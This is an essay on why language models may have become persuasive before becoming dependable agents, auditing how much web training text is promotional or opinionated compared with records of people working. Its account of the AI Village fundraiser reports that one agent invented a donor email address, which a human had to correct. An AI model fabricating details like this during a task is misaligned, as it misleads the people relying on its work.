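# Persuasive text and action traces in language model training data

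## The claim and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a program that produces text, and it gets most of its abilities from training on text that people wrote for other purposes. Developers gather much of that text from the web, where advertisements, reviews, opinion columns and appeals for money are common but step-by-step records of people carrying out long tasks are rare. This imbalance is one possible explanation for why language models became persuasive before they became dependable at practical work.

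Researchers who build coding models already apply half of this idea to software. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a published code repository (the collection of files that makes up a program) as the "terminal state" of a process whose planning and debugging are no longer visible. They attribute models' trouble with large software projects to training on such finished code.

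### How a language model is trained

Training starts with a corpus, the collection of text the model reads. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, describe modern corpora as trillions of tokens, most of them from crawls, in which a program visits web pages and saves them. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a word. Developers clean the crawl before training. Wettig and colleagues cut a pool of 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion by applying simple rules and removing duplicates. Many developers then apply a quality filter, a program that scores web pages and keeps only some of them. Filtering also changes the balance of registers, which are varieties of text defined by their situation and purpose, such as opinion, instruction or advertising.

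Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The error for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the error is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The procedure is the same for an argument, a recipe or a train timetable, so the model gets better at continuing whatever kinds of text the corpus contains.

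Post-training comes last and shapes behaviour. The model learns by imitating chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Between pre-training and post-training, many developers now add mid-training, which is continued next-token training on selected data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and some papers, including one by Zeng and colleagues, use "continual pre-training" instead.

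The training stages differ greatly in size. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and a combined 150 billion for mid-training and a stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. Post-training of the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens. Scarce material can therefore make up a large share of a later stage. A model may be trained on almost no records of work in pretraining and many afterwards, so a statement about what a model "was trained on" needs to specify the stage.

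### A letter, a guide and a log

Fundraising is a convenient example because it requires both skills. A fundraiser has to find words that persuade people to give, and also has to open accounts, reach donors, notice what has failed and try again.

A fundraising letter is finished text, meaning text published as a completed product without the work that led to it. It is also persuasive text, which is finished text whose purpose is to change what a reader believes, buys or does. Fundraising letters are short and regular in form. The appeals that Lukk (2026) wrote as test material in *FairFund-Bench* open with a name and a request, give some account of the need, and close with thanks. To make them realistic, Lukk compared them with 1,291,163 American campaigns from the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. That number gives some idea of how many such texts people have written.

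A fundraising guide is instructional text, which explains how to do a task but doesn't record anyone doing it. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Fundraising Letter* (1993) explains how to write an appeal for one reader or for hundreds, and notes that the envelopes and mailing list matter too. Such advice gives sensible steps, but it can't show what a particular fundraiser saw when one of those steps went wrong.

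Logs are harder to find. According to the dissertation *No magic, just rhetoric*, research on the language of fundraising has concentrated on letters, proposals and other written products, with little on what fundraisers say when they visit a donor. One fundraising campaign has a detailed public log, but AI agents ran it. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. In April 2025 the AI Village, a project that lets the public watch agents work on their own computers, gave four agents a shared goal. Its publisher, AI Digest, records the goal as "Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it". Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents ran for about two hours a day over 30 days and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

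The work behind those sums consisted mostly of small steps, many of them wrong. AI Digest counted 2,251 computer actions by one agent, OpenAI's o1, in 13 days. A model-written timeline summary at AI Digest, which warns that it may contain inaccuracies, describes several agents typing an email's subject into the recipient field. It also describes documents that teammates could not open even after the agents had changed the sharing settings, tested the links and checked the permissions. Tekofsky recounts that another agent drafted thank-you messages to donors and then made up an email address to send them to. A human had to point out that the address was not real.

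The agents also produced tweets, a press release and a donation page. These are the parts that resemble the letter, and they are usually the only parts of an ordinary fundraiser that are published online.

| | Fundraising letter | Guide to fundraising | Log of a fundraiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Present as a request to the reader | Present in general terms | Present as the instruction the actor received |
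| Observations | Absent | Absent, apart from invented or selected examples | Each screen, reply and error message, when the actor saw it |
| Actions | Absent; the letter is the result of some | Recommended steps in a tidy order | Every step in the order taken |
| Errors | Edited out | Common mistakes, as warnings | Present, repetitions included |
| Corrections | Edited out | General advice | Each attempted repair, including those that failed |
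| Outcome | Absent | Expected or illustrative | The result of each step and of the whole task |

The last column describes an action trace: a time-ordered record of a task in which each action appears with the goal, what the actor observed and what happened next, failures included. Papers on agents usually call it a trajectory. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of training for software agents, defines one as

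τ = (q, R, {(a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T)}, y)

Here q is the task description and R is the state of the code repository. Each a is an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and each o is the resulting observation. The last term, y, is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The definition also fits fundraising if R is the state of the accounts and websites involved, but the outcome there is a sum of money, with no natural cut-off between failure and success. *AgentTrek* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also counts the actor's reasoning as part of a good trace.

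The AI Village log is a synthetic trace, meaning that a model produced it by working in a software environment. Such traces are now easy to find. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) collects 345,667 of them from 21 public benchmarks. But they could not exist until models could act, which was too late for the training data of the first fluent models. Traces recorded from people did not depend on models being able to act, so their scarcity needs a different explanation.

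Some documents are harder to classify. A recap of a fundraiser recounts a task, but its author picked the episodes afterwards, so it is finished text. A pull request, which is a proposed change to a program together with its discussion, records more of the task, including which files the developer changed. But *daVinci-Dev* points out that it omits how the developer found those files, what they read before editing them, and how test results altered later attempts.

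These differences matter because a language model is trained to predict each token from the text before it. In a letter, that text is the earlier part of the letter, so the model is trained to continue an appeal. In a trace, the text before an action includes the goal and the latest observation, so the model is trained to choose an action in light of what has just happened. Zeng and colleagues leave observations out of the error calculation, so their model is trained to predict only thoughts and actions.

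Persuasion has an advantage here that does not depend on the quantity of data, because producing the text is itself the task. A model that writes a good fundraising letter has completed that task, while writing a good report about a fundraiser does not raise money. However, fundraising letters rarely show whether anybody gave, so a corpus of them shows what persuasive writing looks like but provides little evidence of which letters work.

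### What needs explaining

Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved British adults' political opinions by roughly 9 to 12 percentage points, depending on the version, in experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Xu and colleagues (2025) list GPT-4o as completing 13.1% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. By 2026, AI systems were out-persuading champion debaters and professional canvassers in text chat, in experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

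Agents improved greatly over the same period. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that asks agents to resolve reported problems in real software. In January 2026, *daVinci-Dev* presented 58.5% as the best result for an open training recipe at its model size. In October, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reported 74.3% for one of Nvidia's models. The comparison is rough because the models and agent software differed. The Nvidia model solved only 15.7% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a harder benchmark of longer tasks, which suggests that task length still mattered for a model of that kind. That score does not show the limit of what agents could do by then.

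Real-world results alone are a poor guide to skill. When the AI Village repeated its fundraiser in 2026, the newer agents built several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but raised only $510, less than the first fundraiser. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a smaller and less excited human audience.

Because agents have improved so much, the question is largely which of the two skills came first and what each one required. Web crawls already included persuasive text, but developers had to manufacture action traces. Xu and colleagues did so for web browsing at about $0.55 per trace, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes the construction of more than one million executable software tasks because suitable trajectories were scarce. Any gap that remains on the longest tasks also needs explaining, but the explanation could be right about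 the past even if that gap closed.

### Three premises

The explanation rests on three premises, and each can be false while the others are true.

The composition premise is that the pretraining corpus holds much persuasive text and few action traces. Singhal and colleagues support part of it when they write that pretraining corpora "usually contain almost no agent interactions". But their statement covers only agents, and people leave traces too. Troubleshooting threads on forums, commit histories and server logs all preserve some of the sequence of a task. The premise would fail if such material were plentiful, or if filters removed most of the persuasive text before training. Even a small share could be a large amount, since one token in ten thousand of Olmo 3's pretraining text would come to about 590 million tokens. Researchers can test the premise directly by auditing a corpus, which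 involves sampling and labelling its contents.

Even a very lopsided corpus would explain nothing unless models become good at what their corpus shows them. This learning premise might fail for persuasion if the skill comes mostly from something other than persuasive text. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found larger gains in persuasiveness from post-training and prompting than from model scale, which is a reason for caution. The premise might fail for agency if models can work out procedures from finished text and guides. Learning theory offers predictions about both cases, but ablations offer firmer evidence because they train otherwise identical models with one ingredient changed and measure the effect. Attempts to reconstruct the missing steps behind finished text are also relevant, because they show how much of a procedure can be recovered from its product.

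The sufficiency premise is that the difference in data produces a difference in skill large enough to account for persuasion arriving before dependable agency. A shortage of traces could do substantial harm and still be a minor cause, because long tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to the corpus. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time and no mistake can be repaired, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time. The standard for success is also lower for persuasion. Shifting average opinion by nine points counts as success, while filling in nearly all of a form correctly may achieve nothing. Comparing skills can help separate these causes, especially where a skill has plentiful traces but long tasks, or scarce traces but short ones. Comparing agents over time can also help, by showing whether they improved when developers added traces or when something else changed.

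## How much web text tries to persuade

The composition premise is that language models learn from text full of persuasion. Wettig and colleagues provided a way to check this in February 2025, when they labelled their 200-billion-token corpus from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They labelled pages by topic and, separately, by format, which covers a page's style, purpose and origin. The separation is useful because persuasion is a matter of purpose, and a page about tax can be a statute, a news report or an appeal to vote against the statute.

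By one count, user reviews and pages that openly promote something make up about 21% of web text. The share passes 50% if essays, editorials and personal blogs also count as persuasive. It falls sharply if the developer filters the corpus for quality before training.

### Labelling the corpus

Running a large language model over 200 billion tokens would be extremely expensive, so Wettig and colleagues had one label a sample of pages and trained a small model to imitate it. They defined 24 formats and asked Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, to choose the best match for each page based on its text and web address. If a page mixed formats, the model had to pick the most prominent. They trained the small classifier, which has 140 million parameters, first on a million labels from a cheaper model and then on 80,000 from the large one. They then used it to label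 the whole corpus.

The classifier matched the large model's choice of format 91.8% of the time overall, and 80.5% for the format it handled worst. Both figures somewhat overstate the classifier's performance because they cover only the pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, which leaves out about a fifth of the test pages. They also measure agreement with the large model, which repeated its own choice of format on 97% of pages when the researchers changed the random order of the definitions and examples.

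People seem to agree with each other less than the models do. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the company Essential AI adopted the same format categories for a much larger corpus and enlisted six people to check the labels. Three of them labelled one set of 575 pages and three labelled another, giving each page a format, a subject, a depth of reasoning and an education level. Essential AI measured their agreement with a variant of Cohen's kappa:

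κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Averaged over the four kinds of label, pairs of people scored between 0.38 and 0.54, while two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.81 with each other. These averages combine format with other judgements, so they don't give an error bar for any single format. They suggest that models apply such definitions more uniformly than human readers would, so small differences between formats deserve little weight.

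Wettig and colleagues measure shares of tokens, and shares of pages could be quite different. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus drawn from the German academic web, PDFs make up 9% of documents but 27% of tokens because they are much longer. Tokens are the better unit here because a model makes one prediction per token in training, so a long essay counts for far more than a short advertisement.

### From a fifth to a half

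Product pages are the largest openly promotional format, at 11.5% of tokens. Organisational news, which includes press releases and company blog posts, adds 3.4%. Spam and advertisements add 2.2%, and organisations' descriptions of themselves add 1.7%. These four formats total 18.8%, or 20.7% with user reviews (1.9%) included.

Instructional text makes up 6.2% of the 200-billion-token corpus, or about 12 billion tokens, compared with about 41 billion for promotion and reviews. Tutorials, which include recipes, account for 3.6%, customer support pages and question-and-answer forums for 0.8% each, technical documentation for 0.6% and lists of frequently asked questions for 0.4%. None of the scheme's 24 formats is for action traces, so instructions are the closest it has to a record of work.

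Even the 20.7% figure involves some judgement. The product format includes university course descriptions, and organisational news includes announcements from government agencies, which may not be selling anything. A user review may be a complaint from someone with nothing to gain. But the total leaves out "top 10"-style listicles (3.1%), which often recommend things to buy, and content listings (7.9%), which include product catalogues. The total may therefore be too high or too low, and the audit gives no way to tell which.

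Essays and blogs affect the total more. The format that Wettig and colleagues call nonfiction writing, at 6.6%, includes memoirs, obituaries and magazine profiles as well as editorials, so its figure combines clearly persuasive text with text that usually isn't persuasive. Counting the whole format raises the total to 27.3%. Personal blogs are the largest format, at 22.9%, and their definition includes both personal experiences and opinions. Adding them raises the total to 50.2%. Comment sections and discussion forums, at 8.3%, would raise it to 58.5%.

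The case for the narrow count is that text should count as persuasive only if its purpose is to persuade. A blogger who describes a disappointing holiday has expressed an opinion about a hotel, but may not care whether anyone else stays there. If every text with a point of view counted, almost any large collection of human writing would be mostly persuasive, and the premise would no longer identify anything special about web text.

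The broad count is more relevant if the skill to be explained is political persuasion, which Hackenburg and colleagues studied by measuring changes in people's political opinions after a conversation. The narrow count includes a great deal of text with little bearing on that skill, such as product pages for running shoes, which seldom have to answer an objection or defend a contested claim. It also excludes some of the most relevant text on the web, such as blog posts about rent control, which may do both. Advertisements and appeals would be better material for learning to write a sales pitch or a fundraising letter.

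The broad view is convincing for editorials and for blogs that argue a case. It is much less convincing for blogs as a whole, which alone nearly double the total. A sensible estimate would include only some blogs, but a scheme that gives each page one format doesn't show what proportion to include.

The scheme in *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) is better suited to this problem. A page can have several content types, including one for opinion pieces and editorials, which covers writing that takes a stance and aims to persuade. A separate five-level scale rates commercial bias, or how much commercial interests affect a page's objectivity. A blog post that recommends a camera and links to a shop could therefore count as both a review and an opinion piece, and also rate high for commercial bias. Idahl and colleagues have released more than three billion sets of annotations,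 which other researchers can use to try different definitions of persuasive text. They checked the annotations against those of another model, Gemini-3-Pro, so this scheme also relies on a model's judgement.

They compared six European languages and found that commercial bias was one of the two properties that varied most between them, even though all the text had gone through the same collection and cleaning process. The English-language shares therefore may not hold for the rest of a multilingual corpus.

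### A count by register

Linguists were classifying web pages by register well before anyone trained a large language model on them. According to *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025), early studies used lists of registers that researchers presumed to be typical of the web, and missed much of its variety. In 2015 the linguists Jesse Egbert, Douglas Biber and Mark Davies described a human-labelled collection intended to cover the full range of English web pages, which became known as the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE). Other researchers later trained classifiers on it and extended the approach to more languages.

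One of those classifiers supplied the register labels for HPLT v2, a collection of text from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Its labels have a different origin from those of Wettig and colleagues, because the classifier learned from the CORE tradition of register labelling, while theirs learned from Llama. Myntti and colleagues list the approximate amount of English text in each register:

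| Register | What it covers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements and commercial sites | 421 billion |
| Opinion | Opinionated texts, including reviews, opinion blogs and sermons | 416 billion |
| How-to and instructions | Recipes and other instructions | 100 billion |

There is about four times as much commercial persuasion alone as instruction. In the format audit, the ratio was a little over three to one, counting reviews. Opinion writing is about as common here as advertising. This gives some support to the broad count, because the opinion register includes opinionated blogs but not all blogs.

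These rows overlap. The classifier gives a page every register that scores above 0.4, so a page can have several registers or none. An opinionated sales page, for example, may appear in both of the first two rows. The combined amount of persuasion and opinion could therefore be from about 421 billion tokens, if all the opinion text also counted as commercial persuasion, to 837 billion, if none of it did. Another 70 billion tokens in the collection are labeled as both how-to and informational description.

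Adding up the registers would also be a mistake, and percentages calculated from the list would mean very little despite looking precise. Myntti and colleagues list 781 billion tokens for descriptions of things and people, but only 695 billion for informational description, the broader register that includes them.

The two audits used different categories and classifiers, but both found several times as much commercial persuasion as instruction. They are not fully independent, because both corpora draw on Common Crawl. Myntti and colleagues chose a lightly cleaned version of HPLT v2 because heavier cleaning might have removed more of some registers than of others.

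### After the quality filter

Many developers train on a more selective corpus than either of these. Wettig and colleagues tested two widely used quality filters on their 200 billion tokens, keeping the highest-scoring 30 billion or so with each. One filter, FineWeb-Edu, uses a small model trained to predict Llama-3-70B's ratings of educational value. The other, DCLM-fasttext, scores text higher when it contains short word patterns typical of a chosen set of good examples. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*, those examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

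The filters changed the balance of formats considerably. The figures below are from Wettig and colleagues, except for the two totals, which are sums of their figures.

| Share of tokens (%) | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Organisational news | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Organisations' self-descriptions | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
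| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Total for promotion and reviews | 20.7 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Nonfiction, including editorials | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Total for instructional formats | 6.2 | 10.6 | 10.5 |

Before filtering, there was more than three times as much promotional and review text as instructional text. After filtering, there was more instructional than promotional text under either filter. The quantity of advertising is therefore a much weaker explanation for persuasive skill in models trained on filtered text.

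Argument fared better. The share of essays, editorials and other nonfiction doubled under FineWeb-Edu and rose by two-thirds under DCLM-fasttext. The original corpus contained about 23 billion tokens of product pages and 13.2 billion tokens of nonfiction. DCLM-fasttext kept about 0.8 billion tokens of the product pages (less than 4%) and about 3.3 billion of the nonfiction (25%), so a passage of nonfiction was roughly seven times as likely to be kept as a passage from a product page.

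The filters probably favour essays because good argumentative prose resembles educational prose. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a classifier that scores pages from 0 to 5 for "academic topics and polished content". A newspaper column on interest rates could score well even if it was written to attack the central bank, while a page of shoe sizes and prices would not. DCLM-fasttext's use of Reddit explanations may be why comment sections and forums make up a larger share of the pages it keeps. Both filters also raise the share of text about politics, which Wettig and colleagues' topic labels put at 7.9% of the original corpus, 8.5% after FineWeb-Edu and 12.4% after DCLM-fasttext.

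But instructional text grew along with nonfiction, so the gap between them stayed small. Their shares were almost equal before filtering, at 6.6% for nonfiction and 6.2% for instructional text. They were still almost equal after DCLM-fasttext, and nonfiction had only a modest lead after FineWeb-Edu. Argument greatly exceeds instruction only if a good part of the blogs and comments counts as argument. The broadest of these definitions counts all nonfiction and blogs as persuasive, along with promotion and reviews. Under that definition, the persuasive share falls from 50.2% to 38.7% with FineWeb-Edu and to 43.3% with DCLM-fasttext, a much smaller proportional fall than for promotion and reviews alone.

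A filter can also change which pages remain within a format. Wettig and colleagues studied this by training models with about a billion parameters on randomly chosen pages, matching the proportions of topics and formats in the filtered text. Matching the proportions reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benchmark improvement but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's, which suggests that DCLM-fasttext depends more on selecting particular pages within each format. The product pages it keeps might contain more explanation and less sales talk than those it removes, but the share of pages in each format doesn't measure that.

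Some heavy advertising gets through filtering. Idahl and colleagues examined 10,000 pages from each of the five quality tiers in Nemotron-CC, a filtered English corpus, and found heavily commercial pages and pure marketing even in the "high" tier. If promotion and reviews made up only 6.3% of a trillion-token corpus, that would still be 63 billion tokens.

A model's date also matters because the explanation concerns models that became persuasive early. *Essential-Web v1.0* dates the introduction of general classifier-based filtering in open datasets to 2024. Earlier open datasets, such as C4 from 2019, relied on simple rules and deduplication, so the unfiltered shares probably describe them better. But OpenAI was already selecting web pages by their similarity to preferred texts when it trained GPT-3 in 2020.

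### Newer corpora and missing information

More recent projects have labelled far more text, but their categories don't always show whether it tries to persuade. *Olmo 3* (2025) divides an 8-trillion-token pool of web text, part of the Dolma 3 corpus, into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. It uses a faster version of Wettig and colleagues' topic classifier and doesn't classify by format. *Olmix* (2026) gives topic counts for the filtered DCLM corpus, including 611 billion tokens on politics and 310 billion on finance and business. These counts show that text about politics is abundant, but they don't distinguish a campaign speech from a neutral explanation of how a parliament works.

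Essential AI's 24-trillion-token corpus is more promising. Besides the 24 formats, it has a second set of labels that includes categories for promotions and advertisements, online shops, and reviews. Researchers could use these to estimate the amount of advertising in the corpus's 23.6 billion pages. But the second set puts news and opinion columns in a single category, so it is less useful for estimating the amount of argument. These pages are what remained after cleaning removed about 90% of the original crawl, and advertising may have been more or less common in the discarded part.

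The intent behind a page is harder to determine. Llama had a page's text and address, but no information about who paid for the page or what they hoped to achieve. A flour company may publish a good recipe to sell flour, but the page could be counted as a tutorial, with no record of its commercial purpose. Wettig and colleagues note a similar problem when they define organisations' self-descriptions, which can resemble neutral reference articles while containing self-promotion.

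Debates are also difficult to find. Wettig and colleagues considered separate formats for comment sections and discussion forums, but merged them because models had trouble telling the two apart. The combined format includes both arguments about immigration and congratulations on wedding photographs. Some of it is probably closer to conversational persuasion than anything else on the web, because people make claims and have to respond to objections. Other debates may be among the audio transcripts, which make up 2.5% of the corpus and include speeches, court hearings and podcasts. DCLM-fasttext raises the combined format's share to 12.4% and the transcripts' share to 5.1%, but these figures don't measure how much of either is debate.

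The largest gap concerns the models that people use. Essential AI notes that even the developers of open-weight models, whose parameters are available to download, rarely disclose what is in their training data. Public audits also cover only web text, while developers commonly add other sources. For example, the collection described in *Olmix* includes code and scientific PDFs, neither of which is likely to contain much advertising. Promotional text would then make up a smaller share of the whole corpus than of the web text.

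Developers can also change the proportions deliberately. Wettig and colleagues searched for a mix of formats that would improve results on two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of common sense. The resulting mix raised tutorials from 3.6% to 20.3% of the text and almost eliminated user reviews. Instructional formats made up about 24% of the mix, and promotion and reviews made up 7%. A commercial developer using a similar mix would have trained its model on more than three times as much instruction as promotion, the reverse of the ratio in the original corpus.

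## How much web text records people at work, and why so little

The composition premise also requires action traces to be rare in web text, but nobody has yet directly measured how common they are. The web page formats defined by Wettig and colleagues don't include one for records of work. A page showing someone's terminal session could count as documentation (which includes source code), structured data, a forum thread, or even spam (which includes pages with no apparent purpose). Any estimate therefore has to combine the sizes of separate datasets with an assumption about the length of a trace.

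By one estimate, three large sets of traces recorded from people would make up a little over one token in a thousand if a developer added them all to a six-trillion-token corpus. Partial records, which keep some steps of a task and lose others, would make up about one in a hundred. Almost all of these partial records concern software.

### What partial records leave out

Programmers leave more records of their work than most people, though only partial ones, because their tools save the work as it progresses. A commit is a saved set of changes to a program, with a short message describing them. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced CommitPack, four terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages. A commit shows a file before and after a change, but not the search for the right file, the tests that failed or whatever the programmer tried and abandoned before saving.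 Muennighoff and colleagues wanted examples of an instruction paired with its result, so they kept only commits whose messages read like instructions, which left about two gigabytes.

In an issue thread, a user reports a problem such as a crash, often pastes the error message, and answers the maintainers' questions. The thread therefore contains a goal and some observations, but the repair usually happens elsewhere and appears only as a link to the finished change. Pull requests contain the repair but little of the search that led to it.

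The Stack v2 is a large public collection of source code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set of about 900 billion tokens that combines this code with other material. Pull requests account for 19.5 billion of these tokens, issues for 11.1 billion and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow for 10.3 billion.

Posts on troubleshooting forums come closer to a trace than anything else ordinary people write. Someone says what they wanted to do, what they tried and what happened, and may return to report whether a suggestion worked. But they usually write the first post from memory, after several failures, and mention only the attempts that seem relevant. Many threads end before anyone says whether the problem went away. On Stack Overflow, users also edit questions and vote for the best answers, which helps later readers but hides the order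 in which people solved the problem.

Chat logs preserve that order better. *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (Lowe, Pow and colleagues, 2015) contains almost a million conversations from chat rooms where people sought help with the Ubuntu operating system. A helper suggests a command, and the other person runs it and describes the result. The log includes the advice and the description, but no direct record of the action on the computer.

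A computational notebook mixes code, notes and the output of running the code, so actions and observations appear side by side. However, the order on the page may differ from the order in which the author ran the code, and rerunning a piece of code replaces its earlier output. A notebook can therefore look as if it worked the first time, even if the author spent an afternoon fixing errors. Lozhkov and colleagues include notebooks in two overlapping forms, of 16.3 billion and 14.7 billion tokens.

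Terminal recordings preserve the errors because they show everything that appeared in a text window, in order. But they often leave out the goal and the person's reasons, and they may also lack the actions. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) includes recordings of 1.5 million games of NetHack, a long and difficult adventure game that people play in a terminal. The recordings show the screen but not the keys that the players pressed.

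Game transcripts are the main exception to the shortage. The chess site Lichess publishes billions of games, with every move and the result. Anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the board at each step, so only the players' thinking is missing. Chess may therefore have a larger number of complete public traces than all office work. But chess games offer little help with booking travel or closing a company's accounts.

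Developers can gather some of this scattered material. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that predicts how a computer will respond to an agent's actions. Its training material included public terminal recordings, logs of agents using tools, and records of programs running in code repositories. The team calls these traces noisy and often incomplete, and built a chain of specialised agents to find, clean, divide and score them. The collection has more than 10 million trajectories, but the team's own agents produced most of them, and there is no separate count for the public ones. The team writes that no existing public dataset had the range and volume it needed.

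### Traces recorded on purpose

Researchers who want complete traces from people generally have to commission them. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues) describes 36,000 demonstrations of people using websites, with about 623,000 steps in total. The earlier Mind2Web dataset has 2,400 demonstrations and 17,000 steps. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) is much larger, with about 715,000 demonstrations on simulated phones, but they average six or seven steps each.

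For MolmoWeb, crowdworkers received a task divided into smaller parts, such as finding a recipe site and then searching it. A browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling and typing, and took screenshots. If a worker couldn't finish a part because the page had changed, they did what they could and noted the failure. Another person reviewed each recording, and the team revised or re-collected those that failed.

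The result is close to a full action trace, but it doesn't record what the worker was thinking, so the researchers added written thoughts afterwards. The review also removes some failures, which matter if a model is meant to learn how people recover.

A greater limitation is that the recorded tasks are short. The MolmoWeb demonstrations average about 17 steps, which a person can complete in a few minutes, and none of these three sets records somebody working on one problem for a week. The explanation being tested concerns long tasks, but even the best public traces from people mostly cover short ones, which models found easiest.

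### An order-of-magnitude estimate

The estimate depends on the length of each trace. Trajectories in *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s reinforcement learning set average 19,443 tokens and 13.4 turns, or about 1,450 tokens per turn. At that rate, a MolmoWeb demonstration would be about 25,000 tokens and an Android demonstration about 9,400. Both figures treat screens as text, although the original recordings are images.

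The table compares each set with Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens.

| Material | Basis for the estimate | Tokens | Size relative to the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 17,000 steps | 25 million | 0.0004% |
| MolmoWeb, human demonstrations | 623,000 steps | 0.9 billion | 0.015% |
| Android in the Wild | About 4.6 million steps | 6.7 billion | 0.11% |
| Stack Overflow | Reported size | 10.3 billion | 0.17% |
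| GitHub issues | Reported size | 11.1 billion | 0.19% |
| Pull requests | Reported size | 19.5 billion | 0.33% |
| Notebooks | Reported size, with and without overlap | 16.3 to 31.0 billion | 0.27% to 0.52% |
| All Qwen-AgentWorld trajectories, mostly synthetic | 10 million at 19,443 tokens each | 194 billion | 3.3% |

The three sets recorded from people total about 7.7 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the corpus. The share would be 0.04% if turns averaged about 480 tokens, as they do in Qwen's terminal trajectories, and 0.19% if they averaged about 2,170, as do turns in which an agent calls outside tools.

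The partial records total 57 to 72 billion tokens, or roughly 1%. This excludes commits, which are hard to count fairly. CommitPack would be about a trillion tokens at four bytes per token, but it stores the whole file before and after each change, so nearly all of that is finished code, much of it appearing twice.

Promotion and reviews make up at least 6% of web text even after quality filtering. If the whole corpus were web text, that would be about 370 billion tokens, nearly 50 times as much as the three sets of complete human traces but only five or six times as much as the partial records. The size of the imbalance therefore depends heavily on whether a model can learn to do tasks from partial records. If it can, the imbalance described by the composition premise is modest for software but severe for most other work.

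The table leaves out the least certain figure, the number of traces already scattered through the crawl. Forums and comment sections account for about 9% of web tokens. If one token in a hundred there belonged to a reasonably complete account of someone's attempts and their results, the corpus would contain about 5 billion tokens of such accounts, close to the size of the three recorded sets. The one-in-a-hundred share is only a guess, but researchers could replace it with an estimate fairly easily by sampling forum pages and checking each for a goal, actions, observations and a clear order.

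Researchers built the recorded sets from 2023 onwards, too late for the first fluent models. Synthetic traces also came too late, so those models had only the partial records and whatever the crawl contained.

### Why so little gets written down

Money explains part of the difference. A company pays for a product page because readers may buy something. A publisher earns advertising revenue when a search engine sends readers to an article. Some pages exist mainly to attract that traffic, and Wettig and colleagues' spam format includes pages stuffed with keywords to improve their search ranking. A bookkeeper who published a six-hour record of reconciling an account would attract few readers and probably no advertisers. Some people earn money by letting others watch them program or play games, but usually on video, which adds little to a text corpus.

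People who write about their work also leave out the parts that went wrong. The biologist Peter Medawar made a famous version of this complaint in a 1963 talk, *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?* He argued that the standard paper misrepresents the thinking behind a discovery, but he did not accuse scientists of inventing results. The paper presents observations first and makes the conclusion seem to emerge from them, whereas scientists, he said, begin with a guess and use it to decide what to observe.

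Readers have good reasons to prefer a tidy account of the work. Someone who wants to know whether a drug is effective doesn't need to read about a freezer breaking in the lab. Programmers do something similar when they combine small, messy commits into one before sharing it, which makes the change easier to review but removes the false starts from the shared history.

Some steps are difficult to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A good mechanic may recognise a fault from a sound without being able to explain how. Computer work has simpler examples. According to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, which draws on memos seen by Reuters, Meta wanted recordings partly because its models had trouble choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Most people can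 do both, but almost nobody would think to describe how.

Many records of work exist, but their owners keep them private. The best-known public collection of company email has about half a million messages from Enron, and it became public only because American regulators investigated the company after its collapse. A company still in business has strong reasons not to release its emails, which may contain customers' details, trade secrets and remarks about colleagues.

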